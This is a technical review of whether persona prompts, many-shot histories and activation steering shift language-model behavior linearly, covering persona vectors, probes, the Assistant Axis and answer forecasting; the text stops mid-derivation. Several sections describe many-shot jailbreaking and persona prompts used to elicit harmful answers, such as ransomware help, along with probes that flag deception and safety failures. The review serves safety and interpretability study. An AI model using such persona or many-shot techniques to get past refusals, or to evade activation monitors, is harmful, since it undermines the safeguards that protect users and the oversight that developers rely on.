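# How Linearly Persona Prompts and Many-Shot Histories Shift a Language Model's Behavior

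## Persona prompts, example histories and the meanings of linear

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model to answer as a given character or with a given trait. It usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation, which the user normally does not see. A many-shot history fills the context with dozens or hundreds of exchanges, called shots, that all show one behavior. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, yet both can change its behavior a great deal. A single sentence of instruction can make a balanced assistant flatter its users. In many-shot jailbreaking, attackers use long runs of invented exchanges to get past a model's refusals.

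Prompts and histories also change a model's internal activations. Some of those changes run along fixed directions, such as one for flattery and another for malice. A weighted sum of the activations, computed before the model starts writing, might therefore predict what it will write. Researchers call such a relation linear, but the word covers several claims, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another.

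### How a prompt reaches the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a chat model processes a conversation, a program joins the messages into one sequence, with special tokens separating them. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In an example from Lambert's (2026) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot in the style of a pirate, and the user then asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. A many-shot history is added to the sequence in the same way, as a series of earlier user and assistant turns.

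For each token, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far. An activation, written h, is this vector at one token and one layer.

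Feed-forward blocks handle each token separately, so attention is the only way for one token to affect another. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, write the step out. From each token's activation the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of the current token t with the key of each token i up to that point and turns the results into weights:

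a(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The layer then adds a weighted sum of the values to the residual stream, with W a matrix learned in training:

new h_t = h_t + Σ_i a(t,i) W v_i

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. A persona prompt thousands of tokens back still affects the model's next word through this cache.

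The architecture does not guarantee that the effects of two prompts add up when the prompts are combined. In the second formula, each cached token contributes its own vector to the sum, but the weights a(t,i) always total one, so a new instruction or one more shot takes weight away from the tokens already there. The layers above then apply further nonlinear steps to the result.

A second complication is that the model keeps reading the cache while it writes. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures a prompt's effect as the difference between an answer's activations with and without the steering prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, with prompts meant to elicit sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), the difference was large at some answer tokens and close to zero at others. No single activation captures the whole effect. Even the first word of the answer depends on more than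 a middle-layer activation at the end of the prompt, because the layers above read the cache again.

The model multiplies the final layer's vector by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out.

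### Turning behavior into a number

The cleanest measure uses a question with two possible answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of 1,000 statements, each set written around a persona such as psychopathy or narcissism, and asks the model whether each statement is something it would say. The persona's answer is Yes for half the statements and No for the other half, so a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for the persona. The measure is the probability the model gives to the persona's answer, which can be computed from the logits of Yes and No without sampling. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with a system prompt that tells the model to act as a classifier, and pairs the resulting Yes and No probabilities with the model's internal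 embedding of the context.

Most behavior that matters appears in open-ended answers rather than in a Yes or No. To measure it, researchers sample several responses and have a second model, the judge, score each one. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) define persona expression as the expected judge score, from 0 to 1, over the answers the model would give to a question under a given system prompt. Scales from 0 to 100 are more common in this literature.

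A judge's average score is a rougher measure than a probability. An average of 50 can mean that every answer was mildly sycophantic, or that half were extremely sycophantic and half not at all. Counting the share of answers above a threshold separates these cases, but with 20 sampled answers the smallest rate above zero is 5%, so this method can't be used to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in a hundred answers from one that occurs once in a million.

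### Persona vectors, projections, probes and steering

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that represents a trait or concept. The usual kind for character traits is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) followed Chen and colleagues' method for seven traits, in four steps.

1. Write contrasting system prompts. Each trait gets five prompts that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite. The example pair in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who applied the recipe to 240 traits, tells the model in one version to be impolite or harsh and in the other to stay polite and respectful.
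2. Put the same questions to the model under both kinds of prompt and sample its answers. Wu and Henriksson used 20 questions per trait, chosen to give the trait a chance to appear.
3. Filter with a judge. They kept an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing what the prompt asked for and for coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies a stricter contrast to each pair of answers, at least 50 for the trait on the positive side and below 50 on the negative side.
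4. Average and subtract. For every surviving answer, take the mean activation over its tokens at one layer, then take the difference between the two groups:

v = (mean of h over answers that show the trait) − (mean of h over answers that suppress it)

The recipe works only if the model will write examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried it on gpt-oss-20b for the trait "evil", but the model refused to write any positive examples, so one of the two groups was empty and the subtraction was impossible.

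The vector has two uses, and the first is to measure how far an activation lies in the trait's direction. The measure is the activation's projection on the vector, which is the inner product v·h, often divided by the length of v. Li and colleagues compute it at the last token of the prompt, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and before any token of the answer. The vector comes from answer tokens, however, and the trait may not lie along the same direction at a prompt token. Before choosing a layer, Li and colleagues therefore tested how well the projections at each layer separated prompts that ask for a trait from prompts that ask for its opposite.

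The other use is steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Wu and Henriksson used values of 2 and −2 at a layer about halfway up each model.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the standard form, sigmoid(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe and a persona vector for the same trait generally point in different directions. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the trait, so it ignores how activations vary within each group. Under the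 textbook assumption that both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear separator is Σ⁻¹v, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. This improves detection, but it doesn't establish how pushing the model's activations along Σ⁻¹v would change its behavior.

### The formula, and why it uses log odds

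Let h be an activation taken after the prompt and before the answer. The central question is how well this formula describes behavior:

behavior rate = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

An equivalent form uses log odds. If a behavior has probability p, its log odds are log(p/(1−p)), and the sigmoid function turns log odds back into p. The formula therefore amounts to

log(p/(1−p)) = w·h + b

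The formula is true by construction in one case. When Yes and No are the only possible answers, the log odds of Yes equal the logit of Yes minus the logit of No. Each logit is a linear function of the final vector at the token just before the answer, so the log odds are exactly linear in that vector too. Finding this in an experiment would only confirm how the model computes logits. The formula makes a testable claim when h comes from a lower layer or an earlier token, or when the behavior is a whole paragraph rather than one word.

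Testing for a straight line in probability would be a mistake, because a straight line can extend below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model starts at log odds of −4 for some behavior, and two prompt changes each add 2.

| Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The first change takes the behavior from 1.8% to 12%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. If effects added in probability, both changes together would give about 22%, but they give 50%. Each change still shifts the log odds by exactly as much as it does alone, so the two don't reinforce each other, even though the percentages suggest they do. If the same model starts at log odds of 0, the first change adds 38 points and the second adds 10, which makes the second look weaker. These differences arise because a small shift in log odds moves the probability about 14 times as far at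 50% as at 1.8%.

Bayes' rule also gives a positive reason to expect log odds to be the natural scale. The odds of a hypothesis after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Bigelow and colleagues treat a model as if it held a degree of belief that a persona applies. In their account, the examples in a history supply evidence and steering shifts the starting odds, so each adds a term to the log odds. They fitted this account to the model's average behavior over many statements, so it may not hold for individual statements.

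### Four claims

If the formula held for every activation a model could have, and w corresponded to what actually drives the behavior, then replacing h with h + αv would raise the log odds by α(w·v), in proportion to α. If one prompt moved the activation by δ₁, another by δ₂, and both together by δ₁ + δ₂, their effects on the log odds would also add. But researchers fit w and b to a sample of prompts, and the fit can be excellent even if none of this is true. Bigelow and colleagues list three things people mean when they say a model represents a concept linearly: a simple probe can find it, adding a direction steers it, and an activation is a sum of such directions. For predicting behavior, four narrower claims are easier to test.

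The readout claim is that a linear score of the prompt's activations predicts later behavior. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests a simple version by projecting the activation at the final token of a system prompt onto a persona vector and regressing the result against the level of the trait. The claim concerns only correlation, so a probe can satisfy it by reading a feature that the model does not use. For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model's log odds of flattering the user are 2h₁ − 4. The number h₂ tracks how cheerful the prompt is and has no effect on flattery. Suppose also that the collected prompts that ask for flattery are the cheerful ones, and that h₂ equals h₁ in every prompt. A probe that computes 2h₂ − 4 then gives the exact log odds of flattery on these prompts, even though steering along h₂ would not change how likely the model is to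 flatter.

Real probes show a milder version of this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations it reads into thousands of separate features. Some features had a large weight in the probe but little influence on the model's choice between True and False. Removing a set of these probe-only features changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered to both probe and model changed 13%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score more, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features. The probe-only features still had some influence on the model's answers, since removing random features changed only 1% of them. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap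 narrowed to 8.5% against 12.2%.

The dose claim is that the log odds of a behavior move in proportion to the steering strength, or to some fixed function of the number of shots, such as a power of it. This is a causal claim, and whether it holds can depend on the direction chosen. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the difference of means, which persona vectors use, and the best separator, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, the direction that steered best lay closer to the difference of means than the one that detected best. Still, steering well need not make detection much worse. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to directions along which the model responds, steering improved substantially and median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

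Judge scores, like probabilities, have a ceiling, so some results that seem to contradict the dose claim may not. Zeng and colleagues report that steering barely raised nine traits of task-oriented behavior, such as resourcefulness, that two models already showed strongly. Such small changes are compatible with a steady dose, since on a probability scale, adding 2 to the log odds of a behavior at 95% raises it only to 99.3%. Bigelow and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. They found that steering had no clear effect on behavior in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, though they could not tell whether the cause was the models or their method of making the vectors.

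The additivity claim is that the joint effect of two prompts or two traits equals the sum of their separate effects in log odds. Two directions can fail to add even if each has a regular dose-response on its own. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two persona vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, and in some pairs both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they did alone. Testing additivity requires only the model's outputs, so prompts can pass the test even when nobody has found a direction. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reports that two changes to a prompt, one of them a chain-of-thought instruction, shift the log-likelihoods of responses by amounts that roughly add. This result is only suggestive, because the log-likelihoods of responses are related to the log odds of one behavior but are not the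 same measure.

The portability claim is that a direction and its slope, fitted in one setting, still hold in another context, wording or model. The flattery probe above fails here too. For a gloomy prompt that asks for flattery, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, the probe predicts a rate of 1.8%, but the true rate is 50%. A direction can also hold in a new setting when its slope does not. For example, if the log odds are 2s − 4 in short chats and 0.5s − 4 in long ones, where s is the projection, prompts have the same ranking in both. But a prompt with s = 2 produces the behavior half the time in a short chat and less than 5% of the time in a long one.

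Reading and steering can also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, but nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

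## Predicting behavior from a prompt's internal representation

The readout claim is the easiest of the four to test. The score can be a projection onto a direction chosen in advance, or the output of a regression that learns weights for the whole activation vector. The test is harder for a direction chosen in advance, because nobody has tuned it to the behavior being predicted.

### Distance from the default assistant

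Lu and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using a direction built from roles. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each. Under every prompt they asked the model the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model marked each answer as fully, partly or not in role. They averaged the activations over the tokens of a role's fully in-role answers to get that role's vector, and did the same with the partly in-role answers to get a separate vector.

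The researchers then looked for the directions along which these vectors differ most, using principal component analysis. The leading direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The three models placed the roles along it in much the same way, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. When the models answered the questions as themselves, with no role to play, their average activation fell almost at the consultant end. That suggested a simpler definition, which the researchers named the Assistant Axis:

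axis = (mean of h over default answers) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

This axis is computed like a persona vector, by contrasting the model's default persona with the average of all the other characters. A high projection on it means the model is answering much as it does by default, and a low one means it is answering as a different character.

To test whether the projection predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned one of the 275 roles and the user asked one of 10 unrelated questions. In the second, the user asked a harmful question, such as one about strategies for a successful ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after every first turn, about 1.2 million combinations in total, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. The projection from the first turn correlated with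 the rate of harmful answers in the second at r = 0.39 to 0.52, with harmful answers more common the further the model had moved from its default persona.

A straight line accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful-answer rates (the square of the correlation). Little of the remaining variance is likely to be sampling noise, because each rate is an average over 440 questions. For a true rate of 10%, the standard error is only about 1.4 percentage points.

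Replacing the rates with log odds might make the relation somewhat more linear, but the projection still couldn't fully predict the rates. Lu and colleagues point out that angel and demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, and that the demon prompt leads to more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default but not in which direction, and no function of the projection alone can give two different rates for the same projection.

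First turns close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far away led to anywhere from very few to many. The relation looks more like an upper limit that rises with distance than like a line, so a correlation coefficient describes it badly. A projection near the default is still fairly good evidence that a role prompt is harmless, at least for roles like the 275 in the study, but a projection far from the default is mostly a reason to look at the prompt.

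This is a looser test of the readout claim than it first appears, because the projection comes from the tokens of the model's first answer, which was already in character. The measurement is early enough to predict the second turn, but it reflects that first answer as well as the prompt.

Lu and colleagues also showed that the axis does more than correlate with harm, by preventing the model from moving too far along it. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only when its projection falls below a floor τ:

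h → h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis. The update raises any projection below τ to exactly τ and leaves higher ones unchanged, because the minimum is then zero. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role data and applied the update at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. On prompts that use a persona to get past a model's refusals, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, without a loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose these settings after trying many, so the figure probably somewhat overstates the effect. The drop does show that the axis influences the answer, unlike the feature that the cheerful-prompt probe tracked. Some harmful answers remained after capping, which is again what one would expect if harm depends on more than distance.

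### What activations add to reading the prompt

Anyone who has the prompt can read it, and a demon persona is obvious from the text. A projection is therefore worth computing only if it provides information that is harder to get by reading the prompt.

The text of a user's message predicts much of where a model's next answer falls on the Assistant Axis. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a simulated user, on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They passed each user message through a small embedding model, which converts a text into a single vector, and used a linear regression to predict the next answer's projection onto the axis. The message embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near their default, while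 emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away from it.

The same embeddings accounted for only 10% of the variance in how much the projection changed from one answer to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. The low figure might also arise because conversations tend to stay on one subject. When one message about grief follows another, an embedding identifies the subject and therefore predicts the projection's level, but that level hardly changes, and the small changes that remain are hard to predict from anything. The high figure for the level is also partly due to the study's design, since the four subjects differ sharply and an embedding can easily distinguish them.

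Lu and colleagues did not check whether an embedding of the role prompt predicts harmful answers as well as the projection does. The embedding might predict them better, because the words of a demon prompt differ from those of an angel prompt in exactly the way that the axis does not capture.

For a given model, the activations at the end of a prompt are a fixed function of the prompt's text, so strictly they contain nothing that couldn't be computed from the text and the weights. But the model's layers may already have done this computation and left the result in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This can be measured by training the same kind of linear probe on the model's activations and on a text embedding, then comparing how well each predicts behavior.

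In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's choices from its activations. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, let the model pick one to complete, and fitted a utility to each task, a number that is higher for tasks that win more of their pairings. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For tasks on a topic the probe had not seen, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on embeddings from a separate 8-billion-parameter text model did worse in both cases, and by a wider margin on unseen topics.

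Persona prompts produced a larger difference between the probes. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and a benign rewrite of each, added a compliant answer to each version, and compared the scores. With no persona prompt, the activation probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the benign ones in Gemma. With an evil persona prompt, it scored them 1.15 higher. The text probe, given the same conversations, shifted in the same direction but still scored the harmful versions lower, by 3.23 without the persona prompt and 1.01 with it.

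A simplified case shows why a text embedding might struggle here. If an embedding were just the sum of a persona vector p and a task vector t, a linear score with weights u would be u·p + u·t. Subtracting the score of a benign task from that of a harmful task under the same persona would cancel u·p, so the gap would be identical under every persona. For the gap to reverse, the vector has to contain some combination of persona and task, such as "harmful, and this character likes harm". A model's layers compute such combinations in order to answer in character, which is how a readout can be linear in the activations but far from linear in the prompt. Real embeddings aren't simple sums, though, and the same text probe did reverse on another test, in which a prompt told the model to lie.

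Despite the reversal, the probe trained on the default assistant predicted the model's actual preferences under the evil persona only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variance. Using the default assistant's own preferences as the prediction did worse, with a correlation of −0.15. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that other probes completely stop tracking what they were trained to detect when the context changes (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*).

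### Predicting success before the answer

Researchers have more often compared predictions from activations with predictions from text when the behavior is whether the model will answer a question correctly. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, had found that simple probes on a prompt's activations could predict the answer's length, the option the model would choose at the end, and the answer's factual consistency. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used trivia questions to find a direction for correctness in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Projections onto this direction, taken after the question and before the first word of the answer, predicted correctness better than black-box methods or the models' stated confidence. The direction also worked on other sets of factual questions, but much less well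 on mathematics.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, focused on mathematics and code, and trained probes directly on whether the model succeeded. They compared these probes with two text-only predictors, one based on question length and the other a linear model on word counts that gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, the probe's ranking of problems had a correlation of 0.64 with the model's true success rates, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.27 for length.

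Simple text features sometimes predicted success better than the linear probe did. Question length was a better predictor for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, and word counts slightly outperformed the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on coding problems.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, are the most relevant to the readout claim because an operator can set how much it reasons. Each predictor estimates whether the most common of five sampled answers to a math problem is correct. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that is trained on the same activations and can find nonlinear relations.

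| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | MLP probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned more, its performance improved, but the linear probe predicted it less accurately. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there but has become less linear, since the MLP recovers much of the loss at the highest setting. They may be right, but the evidence is mixed. When the target was the success rate on competition problems, the MLP did far worse than the linear probe at high reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. The word-count predictor also declined as reasoning increased, so part of the drop is probably because the outcomes became harder to predict by any method. A long chain of reasoning gives a model many chances to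 go wrong or recover, and the probe is applied before any of those steps happen.

How far ahead a probe predicts matters in ordinary writing too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and labelled more than 23,000 events in them as changes within a character, between characters, or in the world around them. At the end of each event, linear probes on the models' activations predicted the types of the events to come. These probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events in every model, but their advantage over probes trained on text embeddings of the story so far was reliable only for the next event.

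Persona traits differ from story events, and a trait set by a system prompt should persist longer than a plot event. Still, the result is a reason for caution when activations seem to predict far ahead. A high score may come entirely from information already clear from the text, and we can't tell without a text baseline.

### Forecasting the whole answer

Every probe so far needs examples with known outcomes, so each new behavior needs a new set. An alternative is to predict the answer's activations, which requires no labels, and then look for behaviors in the predicted activations.

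In the preprint *Affine Anticipation*, Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) sampled one answer to each of 500,000 prompts. They fitted linear and nonlinear maps from the activation at the prompt's last token to a single pooled activation for the answer. They concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that answer representations are "largely linearly predictable from context". He and Jiralerspong (2026) extended this work in *Context-Answer Metamodels*. They sampled four answers per prompt, tested the maps on new kinds of prompt, and checked whether the predictions helped forecast behavior.

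They worked mainly with layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B. The quantity to predict is the mean activation over all tokens of an answer, averaged again over the four sampled answers. The linear version is

predicted answer activation = W h + b

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Because h and the answer activation each have 4,096 numbers, W has about 17 million entries. The researchers fitted it with ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The main nonlinear version was an MLP of 134 million parameters. It also received more of the prompt: a summary of the activations at all its tokens, divided into 32 stretches, instead of the last token alone.

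With few training prompts, the linear map was more accurate than the MLP on all three test sets. As the number of prompts grew, the linear map's accuracy levelled off while the MLP's kept rising, and by 100,000 prompts the MLP was much more accurate. The table shows R², the share of variance in the answer activations that each forecast explains, after training on 500,000 prompts. All the training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WeirdChat is a catalogue of prompts that make models behave unexpectedly, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

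| Forecast | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Linear, 32 stretches | 0.750 | 0.484 | 0.485 |
| MLP, last token | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
| MLP, 32 stretches | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| MLP, all tokens | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |

"Largely linear" is a fair description for ordinary chats, where the linear forecast explains 78% of the variance and the best nonlinear one explains 88%. The linear map falls further behind on the unfamiliar prompts, but much of that shortfall has little to do with nonlinearity at the last token. On IFEval, an MLP given only the last token improves on the linear map by only about 0.04, and giving it all the prompt's tokens adds another 0.18. Much of what the answer will contain is evidently easier to find elsewhere in the prompt, which the model keeps reading through the key-value cache as it writes. Two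 prompts can therefore match at the last token and still lead to different answers. The linear map does worse when given the extra tokens.

With few training examples, a linear probe can match or beat a neural network simply because it has less room to overfit. Researchers often take such a result as a sign that the property is linear, but He and Jiralerspong found the linear map ahead at small sample sizes even where the nonlinear map clearly won with more data. Overfitting could also explain why Lugoloobi and colleagues' MLP fell to 0.11 when predicting success rates on competition mathematics, for which they had 640 training problems.

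Sampling only one answer per prompt, by contrast, probably did little harm to the linear fit in *Affine Anticipation*. One answer is a noisy estimate of the average answer, but the noise tends to cancel over many prompts. When He and Jiralerspong raised the number of answers per training prompt from 2 to 16, the linear map's R² rose only from 0.789 to 0.795.

### From predicted activations to predicted behavior

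A map can predict activations with a high R² and still forecast behavior poorly. R² adds up errors over all 4,096 numbers, so it depends most on the largest sources of variation, which may be the language, subject and format of the answer. In Lu and colleagues' three models, the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chats. If the share is similar in Qwen3.5-9B, a map that missed every difference between personas could still score around 0.7 or 0.8.

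He and Jiralerspong therefore tested behavior directly. They trained linear probes on the activations of real answers to WeirdChat prompts, with labels from GPT-6 Luna, and then applied the same probes to predicted activations. When the forecast is linear as well, the two steps collapse into one. If u and c are the weights and constant of the answer probe, then

u·(W h + b) + c = (Wᵀu)·h + (u·b + c)

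This is the readout formula again, with w equal to Wᵀu. The score for the model's behavior is linear in the prompt's last activation, as it would be with a probe fitted directly to that activation. But a direct probe has to learn all of w from 1,596 labelled prompts, while the two-step version learns W from half a million unlabelled prompts plus the WeirdChat training prompts, and needs labels only for u.

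He and Jiralerspong found that using the forecasts helped a little compared with the best predictor, linear or otherwise, that they could train directly on the prompt's activations. They tested four groups of behavior: any of the catalogued behaviors, safety failures, answers that encourage self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of ability. The MLP forecast identified the offending answers better than the direct predictor in all four groups, though some of the gains were small. By AUROC, a different kind of forecast did best in each group, with the linear one best for deception and false claims. The ranking of the methods probably means little, since there were only 532 test prompts and the best method changed from group to group.

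The choice of answer probe is more informative about linearity. For every behavior group and forecasting method, the researchers also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe, and the linear probe always did better on validation data. The sample was small, so the earlier warning applies here. Still, the results are consistent with behavior being close to linear in the answer's activations, and with most of the nonlinearity lying between the prompt and the answer.

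A forecast of the average answer can miss rare behavior. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous and the rest are ordinary, the mean activation will be almost the same as if all of them were ordinary. He and Jiralerspong also trained models that predict the whole spread of possible answers, which in principle would catch such a case. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of them ranked ordinary chat prompts well by how much their answers vary (a rank correlation of 0.83), although it overestimated the amount of variation by about half. For Gemma 4, the same method's rankings were close to random. Using the full spread did not consistently predict behavior better than using the mean.

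The study includes no text-embedding baseline, but another of its experiments comes close to one. The researchers ran the prompts through an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used its activations to predict the answers of other models. After training on 100,000 prompts, a linear map from Qwen2.5's activations explained 73% of the variance in Qwen3.5's answer activations, compared with 79% for a map from Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4, a model from another company, the figures were 75% and 77%. Qwen2.5 had no access to the internal state of the answering model, so most of what the forecasts capture is information that any competent model can extract from the prompt. The answering model's own activations add the last few percentage points. Those points could still matter for behavior if they reflect how that model differs from others, but nobody has yet measured that.

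None of the three test sets focuses on persona prompts or long example histories. The forecasts also perform worst on prompts unlike the training data, and a history of two hundred identical misdeeds is very different from an ordinary chat. It is not known whether the linear map would be even as accurate on such a prompt as it is on IFEval.

### Which behavior the score predicts

All of these results depend on the outcome researchers chose to predict, and a persona prompt can change one outcome a great deal while barely affecting another that sounds similar. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-reports with their behavior. It gave twelve chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models, standard personality questionnaires and then behavioral tasks adapted from psychology.

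In people, agreeableness is associated with conformity, and self-control with caution. Han and colleagues gave models persona prompts for agreeableness or self-control and looked for the same effects on sycophancy and risk-taking. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, asked again after a user had stated the opposite view, and recorded whether it switched. To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over and was told that some carried penalties.

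Their analysis runs in the opposite direction from a probe, using measurements to predict whether the persona prompt was present. Self-reported agreeableness predicted this very well, with a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95. With the other trait scores held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. With other wordings of the persona prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, a modest effect at most. Risk-taking did not reliably predict the presence of the self-control persona under any wording.

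These prompts described a character but didn't tell the model to give in to users, so the model had to work out what that character would do. Prompts that explicitly ask for flattery do produce it, so the finding doesn't show that persona prompts in general have no effect on behavior. The finding also comes from older models that do not reason before answering, and the largest of them may have behaved more consistently. Han and colleagues tested, without persona prompts, whether models' self-reported traits were related to their behavior in the same direction as in people. Most models scored near the 50% expected by chance, but Qwen3-235B scored 82%.

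In the readout claim, w is therefore specific to the measurement it was fitted to. Harmful answers to 440 questions and the judged answers in WeirdChat are samples of behavior, while the Yes-or-No persona statements that Bigelow and colleagues used are closer to a questionnaire. A linear probe fitted to responses to such statements could give an agreeable persona prompt a very high score and correctly predict how the model would describe itself, yet fail to predict whether the model will back down when a user disagrees.

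## How behavior responds to steering strength

A probe can satisfy the readout claim by correlation alone. Steering is a harder test of linearity because the experimenter sets the dose (the steering strength) and keeps the prompt fixed. If the dose claim holds, the behavior's log odds change linearly with steering strength.

### Why the log odds should follow a straight line

Take the readout formula, log odds = w·h + b, and suppose it describes how the model produces the behavior rather than a pattern in a sample of prompts. Adding αv to the activation gives

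w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The bracket on the right is the log odds without steering. The extra term, α(w·v), does not contain h, so each unit of steering strength should raise the log odds by the same amount, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues derive the steering term in their model this way, assuming that the readout is linear and that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular.

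The formula treats the behavior as one side of a two-way choice, but a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the general case for a simplified model that represents each context as a single vector h and computes the logits directly as Wh, with no layers in between. They assume that concepts are disjoint sets of tokens and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector v is again a difference of means, here between contexts that show a concept and contexts that do not.

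Because the logits are linear in h, adding αv adds α times the difference between the two groups' average logits. A logit is a log probability plus a constant, and the softmax ignores constants. Steering therefore multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they total one:

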